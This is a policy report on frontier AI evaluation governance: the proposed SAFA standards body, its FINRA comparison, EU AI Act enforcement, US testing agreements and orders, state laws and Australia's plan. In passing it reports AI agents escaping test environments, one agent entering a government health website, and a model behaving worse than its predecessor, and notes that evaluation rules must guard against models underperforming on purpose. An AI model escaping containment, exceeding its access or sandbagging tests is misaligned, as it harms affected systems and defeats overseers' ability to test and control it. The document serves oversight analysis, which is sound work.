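Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

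The new body would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier. Developers would submit those models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover dangerous cyber and biological abilities, deception, and attempts to get around safeguards. They would change about every three months. Developers would help design the first tests, but the body would later build its own and keep the questions secret from developers. Participation would be voluntary until the tests had proved effective. After that, a frontier model would have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

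Two days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic broadly agreed on outside testing and a single US-led system that could limit access to dangerous models. The White House was considering something similar. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a body under the SEC.

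The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. The order lacked support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese account, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had objected publicly, and that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

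Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body when Amodei called for slower development on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September and said the idea came from Hassabis's proposal. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch a body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027.

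OpenAI's statement is the strongest evidence that the project exists. The Information attributes the name SAFA, the timetable, the tasks and the reasons for the order's failure to unnamed sources, and the later accounts repeat its reporting. None of the three companies appears to have announced a launch by 4 December 2026.

### What SAFA would do

李 lists four tasks for the new body:

- Support third-party testing of models before release.
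- Write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- Specify how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made.
- Set qualifications for independent auditors.

The third task could be the most useful. OpenAI, for example, decides for itself whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. SAFA could replace that phrase with a minimum number of hours that experts must spend attacking the safeguards and a limit on how many attacks may succeed.

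The auditor qualifications may come too late for their first use. The companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought the government's testing centre, CAISSI, had too few resources and wanted SAFA to run additional tests, but nobody had settled how to divide the work. If SAFA only writes standards, it could manage with a small staff, though outside testers would still depend on developers for access. If it also tests models, it will need a lot of computing power and secure storage for details of its members' unreleased products.

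Membership was also open. The working group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations, although SAFA's standards could apply to them once their models were capable enough. The reports describe no enforcement powers.

The group had discussed possible leaders, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had contacted both. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject well, but Christiano would be advising on rules for a company he has close ties to, and Barnes on rules for tests her own organisation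 carries out.

### How SAFA differs from FINRA

The table compares FINRA with Hassabis's proposal and with the reported plan for SAFA.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The Securities Exchange Act | Not specified | None reported |
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that trade securities for the public | Voluntary testing at first, later a condition of deployment in the US | Undecided |
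| Supervisor | The SEC | Federal government | No government supervisor |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | Not set out |
| Funding | The firms it regulates | Mostly industry | Not reported |
| Board | More public governors than industry representatives | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Not reported |

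FINRA has authority because brokerages must belong to it and it can expel them. A brokerage that loses its membership generally cannot keep serving the public. A developer expelled from SAFA could keep selling its models and would lose only some reputation. Hassabis's proposal would have addressed this by eventually barring models that failed the test from the American market, but only a government can impose that rule.

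Compulsory membership also protects FINRA's income, since a firm that dislikes a decision cannot stop paying its fees and stay in business. FINRA also has thousands of members, so losing one would have little effect on its budget. SAFA would start with three members, and if each paid an equal share, one that left over a decision would take away a third of the budget.

The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties, so smaller firms can complain to the SEC when a rule favours larger ones. Government supervision would also help if the body Hassabis proposes coordinated a slowdown among developers, as he wants it to be able to do. Competitors who agree to hold back their products generally risk violating American antitrust law, and a private body with no public supervisor would be more exposed to a lawsuit.

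Fines work only if they are large enough. A company that cares only about money will comply when:

chance of getting caught × fine > cost of complying

If a 30-day review would cost a developer $200 million in delayed sales, and a developer who skipped it had a 50% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $400 million to deter it from skipping the review. Even FINRA has trouble deterring violations with fines. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to meet their obligations, according to Kahn.

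Senator Elizabeth Warren has also repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that pay for it over the investors it should protect. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved the label, though it advises law firms that bring securities lawsuits and so has an interest in finding bad brokers. An AI body with all of FINRA's powers could therefore still be too lenient, and SAFA as reported would have few of them.

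### What industry groups have produced so far

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already belong to a standards group, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded. Its advice on testing and reporting has given developers some common terms and methods, but they are free to ignore it.

Members' interests can also affect what a document says. The Forum's reporting tiers keep elicitation techniques from the public, and readers cannot tell how much of the reason is safety and how much is commercial. 李 reports that SAFA's planners want a body with more power to implement its standards. Someone who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would help, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new one.

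The Appia Foundation has chosen open specifications, which are technical documents that anyone can read and build on. These suit the parts of testing where everyone gains from compatibility. For example, if all developers stored test transcripts in the same format, an auditor could search them with one program. Open specifications are less suitable for thresholds, because a developer whose model would fail can choose not to adopt them.

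A third group effort produced principles instead of technical rules. In September 2026, King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation ran the confidential discussions that followed and published ten Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence on 4 December, according to its announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). Participants came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026).

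The principles are voluntary, and IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) notes that they do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that one of them requires AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design". An auditor could not check this without knowing which false statements count, how many are too many and who runs the test. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said engineers now have to turn the principles into practice, with clear accountability at every stage and testing as systems change.

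Two passages come closer to a rule. One says developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The other acknowledges that absolute limits on biological weapons, autonomous replication and attacks on critical systems will require international agreement. The companies that took part have therefore backed a document under which industry promises alone are not enough for the most important limits.

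### Why developers might do it well

Speed is one advantage of having developers write the standards. Hassabis's body could update its tests six times in the 18 months ISO's shortest schedule takes. Developers also have much of the scarce expertise. They see a model's new abilities months before anyone else, and they know which settings make it perform best.

Frontier developers also have more money than the government's testers. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It has also stopped publishing its research. Its whole budget would pay for about 385 runs like ARC Prize's $26,000 test of GPT-6 Astra.

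Outside testers have a harder time getting access to models. Today each developer decides what to show them, usually for one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. A common standard could require every participating developer to provide the same things, such as a version of the model without safeguards and enough time to test it.

A common rule would also ease competitive pressure. A developer that waits 30 days for a review loses a month to its rivals, but if they all wait, the order of their releases stays the same. Altman argued similarly on 15 September that coordination could give the industry enough time to work safely, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. He added that people get very scared at any suggestion that some companies might not do the right thing.

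The argument is weaker if important competitors stay out. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. If Meta released a comparable model without waiting, SAFA's members would be at a competitive disadvantage, and they might soon ask to shorten the review.

### The charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

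Gomez has interests too, since Cohere competes with SAFA's founders and Cohere's safety framework got the lowest of SaferAI's twelve grades. But a rule can be good for safety and still hurt small companies more than large ones. A $5 million audit would take 0.05% of annual revenue from a company that earns $10 billion a year and 5% from one that earns $100 million.

Hassabis tried to avoid this by exempting every model below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. This protects most small developers, but it creates a safety problem, because the body would keep raising the benchmark scores that define the frontier. A model that could attack company networks might count as frontier in 2026 and be exempt in 2028, even though it would be just as capable of attacking them. The exemption should depend on whether a model has dangerous abilities, not on how it compares with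 the newest models.

Rules written mainly by closed developers could be impossible for open-weight developers to meet. Hassabis would apply the same rules to open and closed models, and would give open-source representatives seats on the board. However, he also expects developers to fix critical weaknesses after release and to watermark AI-generated images. A company that runs its own model can patch it for everyone the same day, but the developer of an open model cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded, and users can remove a watermarking tool. Some rules that open developers cannot meet may still be justified, since nobody can recall a dangerous open model, but the companies that sell closed models are poorly placed to decide which ones.

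### Standards that members already meet

An industry body can reach agreement quickly by requiring only what its members already do, but that could be little. On SaferAI's grading, a standard containing only the commitments SAFA's three founders share would score no higher than Google DeepMind's 20%, because on each criterion it could do no better than the weakest founder. A standard that combined the best commitments of all twelve companies would score 54%. SAFA's standards would be worth much more if members had to adopt one another's best practices, though each member would then have to change something.

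Senator Bernie Sanders wants "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry". Voluntary standards can lead to binding rules, as they did for bicycle helmets. But a voluntary body can also delay a law if politicians conclude that the industry is handling the problem. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who runs the nonprofit LawZero, told Kahn that he understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary standards but wanted a clear and precise roadmap to mandatory rules, and independent audits.

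Hassabis's proposal lacks such a roadmap. Testing becomes compulsory once someone has shown that it is "effective and robust", but he does not specify who judges this or by when. A developer that dislikes the tests could keep calling for improvements. A better rule would make testing compulsory on a set date, perhaps a year after the first review, unless an independent panel found a serious fault in the method.

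### Conditions for an industry body

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published on 23 July, was written by three policy specialists, two of whom held senior AI posts at the National Security Agency and NIST. They think a FINRA-style body under the SEC is a reasonable idea, but that its success depends on the details. They worry most about funding. Credit-rating agencies took payment from the companies whose debt they rated, and the 2008 financial crisis damaged public trust in that arrangement.

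Their main condition is to separate three jobs, with different organisations and different funding:

- **Specifications**, which define "safe" and "tested". No money from AI companies should pay for this work.
- **Infrastructure**, meaning the shared tools for testing. Industry can pay for these through an engineering body such as MLCommons.
- **Evaluation**, the testing itself.

Hassabis's proposal does not separate them, since one body funded mostly by industry would define the frontier, write the tests and help run them. Neither does the reported plan for SAFA. The condition seems right for thresholds, where an AI company gains directly from a lenient one. It is less convincing for technical details such as how to record a harness, which few people outside the companies know well. Developers could draft those parts and publish the drafts for comment, as NIST does, while an independent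 group decides what to adopt.

The council's paper raises four other problems that a design would have to solve:

- **Secrecy.** A body with early access to every developer's models would be a prime target for spies, and some of its findings would be national security secrets. FINRA's examinations have never produced such information. SAFA would need an arrangement with government before its first sensitive result.
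- **Legitimacy.** Governments in Europe and Asia may not accept standards from an American body that American companies pay for. The public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
- **Access.** Testers need a guaranteed right to examine models, because otherwise they can report only on what a developer chooses to show them.
- **Measurement.** A certificate describes a model on the day of the test, but developers keep changing their models. Standards would have to say which changes require a new test.

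SAFA's founders could meet several of these conditions without waiting for Congress. They could give outsiders a majority on the board, commit their funding for five years so nobody can withdraw it after a bad result, and sign contracts that guarantee testers' access. They could also let an independent group set the thresholds. But SAFA cannot make Meta or a foreign developer join, or keep a dangerous model off the market if its developer leaves SAFA.

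## How do governments put evaluation standards into force?

A government can do things that SAFA cannot, such as fining a developer or ordering a model off the market. It first has to turn a text about testing into a duty, and there are several ways to do that:

- **Name the standard.** US rules require laboratories that test children's bicycle helmets to hold accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025. Everyone knows which document to follow, but the rule goes out of date if the document does.
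- **Presume compliance.** In the EU, the authorities presume that a company following a harmonised standard meets the matching legal duty. A company can use another method, but then has to show that it is good enough.
- **Require the "state of the art".** The EU's AI Act does this for tests of the most capable models, so the duty changes as testing methods improve.
- **Buy only tested products.** US federal agencies do this with cloud computing services.
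- **Enforce a company's own policy.** California lets large developers write their own safety frameworks, and can fine them for not following what they wrote.
- **Make a voluntary agreement.** The White House signed one with six technology companies in September 2026.

None of the AI laws discussed below names a particular test for frontier models or sets a pass mark. Developers still make most of those choices, and the laws differ mainly in who can examine the choices.

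### The EU's duty to evaluate

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The European Commission can add a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* explains.

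Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Developers must also run and document adversarial tests on their own models to look for systemic risks. This wording means the EU doesn't have to amend the law each time a benchmark stops being useful. A developer could have defended SWE-bench Verified as a state-of-the-art coding test in 2024, but would struggle to do so after OpenAI's audit in February 2026.

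The drawback is uncertainty, because a developer and a regulator can disagree about which method is the best available, and both may find an expert to support them. The Act also requires standardised protocols, but few exist.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the Act's short phrase into more detailed commitments. Its safety chapter covers four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

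For a model that is good at hacking, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The developer describes how someone could use the model to cause harm, and chooses tests that fit those scenarios.
2. It sets measurable limits on acceptable risk in advance, so that it can't adjust them after seeing the results.
3. It runs tests that are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. A test lacks internal validity if, for example, the model scored well because the answers were online.
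4. It uses state-of-the-art elicitation, with about as much effort and skill as a realistic attacker would have. It also has to guard against a model that underperforms on purpose.
5. Independent outside evaluators test the model too.
6. The developer compares the estimated risk with its limits, adds safeguards if necessary and repeats the assessment. It should release the model only when every risk is acceptable.
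7. It explains the decision in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and includes any available reports from outside evaluators.

The Code covers every step from evaluation method to release decision, but the developer still chooses how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could therefore follow the Code carefully and release models that pose very different levels of danger. Setting the limit in advance only stops a developer from changing it at the last minute.

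A developer is also exempt from the requirement for outside evaluators if it cannot find anyone suitably qualified, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process. Developers judge similarity from benchmark scores and features such as architecture, and they usually have enough information to do so only for their own models.

The second exception makes sense for a minor update, but some caution seems warranted because GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its predecessor. Similar scores on capability benchmarks would not have revealed this, so a developer that claims the exception should also have to repeat the behaviour tests.

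The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only if a model may pose more risk than comparable models already available in the EU, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### The legal effect of signing

Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon have signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and as of January 2026 Meta had refused to sign. The Act still requires Meta to evaluate any model with systemic risk.

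Under the Act, developers get a formal presumption of conformity only if they follow a harmonised standard, and only for the duties that the standard covers. The delayed European standards described earlier do not cover frontier models, so signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance instead. In practice, the AI Office checks whether they kept their commitments. Under the Code's own terms, signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. A company that hasn't signed has to justify its own method from scratch.

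For example, a signatory that used outside evaluators for a cyber test can cite the relevant commitment and show the evaluators' report. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could argue that its internal team did equally good work, but it would have to convince the AI Office. Signing reduces paperwork and legal uncertainty, and the Commission can count a company's commitments in its favour when setting a fine.

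### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers' duties under the EU AI Act began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, and order developers to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million.

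The Commission can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A recall would be of little use for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

So far, the Commission's only known steps have been requests for information. The AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies replied, and the AI Office was analysing their answers in early November.

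On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the agents that had escaped their test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. Both companies had reported incidents, but Virkkunen said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A duty to report can't help with incidents the developer hasn't noticed, so the Commission also needs to check how well developers monitor their tests.

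Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls the questions an investigation, but Virkkunen spoke of investigations as a possible later step. In October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a sanction.

Any penalty for these incidents would face a legal dispute. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Some legal experts therefore think the Act does not cover a model that escapes during an internal test. A Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during testing, but applies if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

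The official reads the Act as covering the escape but not the careless test set-up that allowed it. Under that reading, a developer could run dangerous tests badly for months and face no duty under the Act until one went wrong. This may be the most important gap in the European rules, because several of the serious incidents of 2026 happened during training or testing.

### The American testing agreements

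The US government has relied on agreements with developers. On 5 May 2026, CAISI (now CAISSI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated earlier partnerships. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. Staff from other agencies can take part in evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

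This is the kind of access UK AISI asked for in 2024, and CAISI got it without a law. But developers can decline to renew an agreement, and the only consequence the announcement describes for a bad result is "voluntary product improvements".

It also does not define the tests. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, wanted the centre to "define, and publish, what it's testing for". According to an editor's note on the article, NIST had removed its press release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also criticises the government's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for not providing for public transparency about the tests and for leaving out other frontier developers.

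### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to prepare a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber abilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Within the same 60 days, agencies also had to prepare a voluntary framework for developers to share such models with the government.

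Several departments develop the benchmarks, including the Department of War through the National Security Agency (NSA). The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides whether a model is above the threshold. A developer that takes part can then do three things:

1. Ask the government, while the model is still in development, whether it counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
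3. Work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

In the order's text, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get access, so the public may have to wait longer. Some accounts, such as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, instead describe the 30 days as the period before public release. Giving trusted partners access first gives power grid operators, for example, a chance to find and fix flaws before criminals can use the same model to look for them.

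An earlier version of the order would have given the government 90 days, but the White House postponed the signing over concerns about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The final order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Crossing its threshold leads to a request for access, but does not require the developer to add a safeguard or delay the public release, as a threshold in a safety framework might.

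On 3 August, the White House said it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework. It did not publish the document or disclose the metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

A voluntary arrangement can still put pressure on companies. TechTarget (2026) warned that participation might be an unofficial requirement for businesses with government contracts. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and treats this as a separate approach from the order. Developers may cooperate with a voluntary review partly because they expect harsher treatment if they refuse. This may be effective, but it leaves them less certain than a published rule would about what could lead to a suspension.

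### Buying only tested products

Governments can promote a standard through their purchasing without requiring every company to follow it. For cloud services, the US uses the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which companies can ignore if they don't want federal agencies as customers. An independent assessor reports on how well a service meets federal security standards, and a federal official reads the report and decides whether to accept the risk.

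The government has also proposed a purchasing condition for AI models, but it is much vaguer. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends that the government contract only with developers whose large language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". No standard test exists for that, so two officials could disagree about the same answers, and a supplier would not know what to prepare for.

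An agency could set precise testing conditions for the models it buys, such as requiring confidence intervals, a description of the harness and a report from an outside tester. These conditions would still apply only to developers that want government business, and only to the version they sell to the government. A company could keep the strongest version of a model for internal use, and no buyer would ask about it.

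### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers a wider range of risks than the June order. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. These should also prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
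- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The accord goes further on training than the Commission's reading of the AI Act does. A company that kept its promise would monitor a model before release, including for the kind of escape that happened in July. But the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies only promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, a job SAFA could take on.

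On 3 December, administration officials and the companies set some dates, according to CNA (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

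The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The auditors could then help find weak points in the drafts, but they could also end up agreeing to a price and scope before anyone knows what needs checking. Because the standards are internal, each company may write its own.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement. The signatories accept in the text that it "may make sense" to put the measures into law eventually, but they set no date or condition for doing so. A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days from its creation in October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its report would be due around the start of February 2027, just after the companies' own deadlines.

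### What a secret standard can achieve

Cyber tests need held-out questions as much as other benchmarks do, and the results can be useful even if only a few people see them. If a classified test shows that a model can break into hospital systems, the government can warn hospitals and help them fix the flaws.

A secret threshold is harder to defend because a developer can't keep a safety margin below a level it doesn't know, and outsiders can't tell whether the government applies the same level to every company. They also can't check the tasks for mistakes, as with any held-out benchmark.

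The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a memo by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, criticises an arrangement in which the NSA helps write the benchmarks and its director decides which models exceed them. An error could cause a needless review of a harmless model or let a dangerous one through, and no outside expert could catch it. Liu also thinks that companies have less reason to volunteer if they can't see the tests or verify that the government treats them all alike.

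She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests. The agencies would still write the benchmarks and the NSA director would still decide, much as federal officials do in FedRAMP. For each benchmark, the centre would report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined. "Undetermined" would suit cases where the model stayed below the threshold but was tested in only a few runs.

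The full memo, in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), estimates a cost of $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. At 15 to 30 evaluations a year, the running costs would be about $0.7 million to $3.3 million per evaluation. Even the lowest first-year estimate is three times CAISSI's annual budget.

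The research centres take no money from AI developers, which makes them more independent than an auditor chosen by the company. But they depend on the Department of War, so they may be less willing to contradict the NSA. Liu concedes that they are "not perfectly insulated". Her proposal would improve the testing but leave the benchmarks as secret as before. As with other held-out tests, the government could publish the definitions and the general method while keeping the tasks classified.

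Liu also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model is a commercial advantage, and under the present order the government and developers could give it to firms they already know. Her draft criteria include a real role in protecting critical infrastructure, adequate security and a log of how the partner uses the model. With published criteria, a small electricity company could see how to qualify. The criteria would not give an attacker useful information, so there is little reason to keep them secret.

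### The case for voluntary rules

The administration argues that American companies lead in AI because the government has not held them back, and that a strong industry also makes the country safer. In the June order, it rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and promises to work with industry. Under the accord, which applies the same idea to safety, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

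The weakness of current tests also supports this approach. If Congress had required a particular coding benchmark in 2025, it might have been trying to repeal that requirement in 2026. The parties to a voluntary agreement can change it as quickly as they like, and such agreements had already led to more than 40 CAISI evaluations by the time the EU gained its enforcement powers.

But a law could leave the choice of tests to an agency while requiring developers to give testers access, publish their methods and report the results. Voluntary rules also depend heavily on reluctant companies choosing to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns that the June order could leave gaps if major developers decline to participate, if the government defines covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The government could address the last two problems by changing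 the framework's terms, but it can't require developers to join a voluntary framework.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law addresses catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

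A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it sets thresholds, assesses whether a model has reached them and uses outside evaluators. It must also explain how it incorporates national and international standards. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can redact trade secrets and material that would endanger the public, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

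California's SB 53 does not prescribe a test, so a developer could comply by accurately describing a weak one. The law's main force comes from a provision that lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to follow its own framework. If a company writes in its framework that it follows NIST AI 800-2 for every cyber benchmark, it would have a legal reason to do so, even though NIST's guideline is voluntary.

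The same provision gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because it is hard to prove that a developer broke a promise to "consider appropriate testing". Developers can also change their frameworks if they publish the new text and a justification. SB 53 would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, though it would have required the company to do so openly, which it did.

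The law also covers some risks before release. Large developers must regularly send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version drops the ban and largely follows California's approach, which requires developers to publish frameworks and summaries of risk assessments. It is stricter than California's law on incidents, which developers have to report within 72 hours. It also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to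 oversee developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These fines are small for a frontier developer. If a company with $20 billion in annual revenue could save $200 million by skipping a required step, a $1 million fine would not deter it, even if it were certain to get caught. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue, or $600 million, would deter it if the chance of getting caught were above one in three. In California and New York, publicity may matter more than the fines, because investors, customers and journalists can use a developer's own published words against it.

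Neither state law requires developers to hire an auditor, though California and Illinois have addressed auditing in separate laws. The federal government may try to limit what states do. The 2025 AI Action Plan proposed restricting federal AI funding for states whose AI rules would make that funding less effective. The Federation of American Scientists considers this criterion too vague and argues that states can develop good practices while there are no national standards.

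### Australia's plan

Australia wants to go further than the American states and make independent evaluation compulsory. Its government announced the plan on 10 November 2026, the same day it released the recommendations of a review into an OpenAI agent that had entered a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties for frontier AI companies that operate in the country:

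- Maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment.
- Identify and manage serious risks.
- Allow independent evaluation of their models.
- Notify the government rapidly of incidents.
- Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks.
- Respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. Because the duties cover development, they could avoid the EU's dispute about whether its rules apply before a model's release. The regulator might still have trouble inspecting a training run in California unless the developer agreed to inspections as a condition of doing business in Australia.

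None of this is law yet. The government announced it without a draft bill or a starting date, and has not defined a frontier AI company, a serious risk, a notifiable incident or the word "rapidly". It has not decided how large the penalties would be or what an independent evaluation would involve. If "allow" only means that a company must let testers use its public product, the duty would add almost nothing. The law would have to specify the fuller access that outside testers need and let them publish their conclusions.

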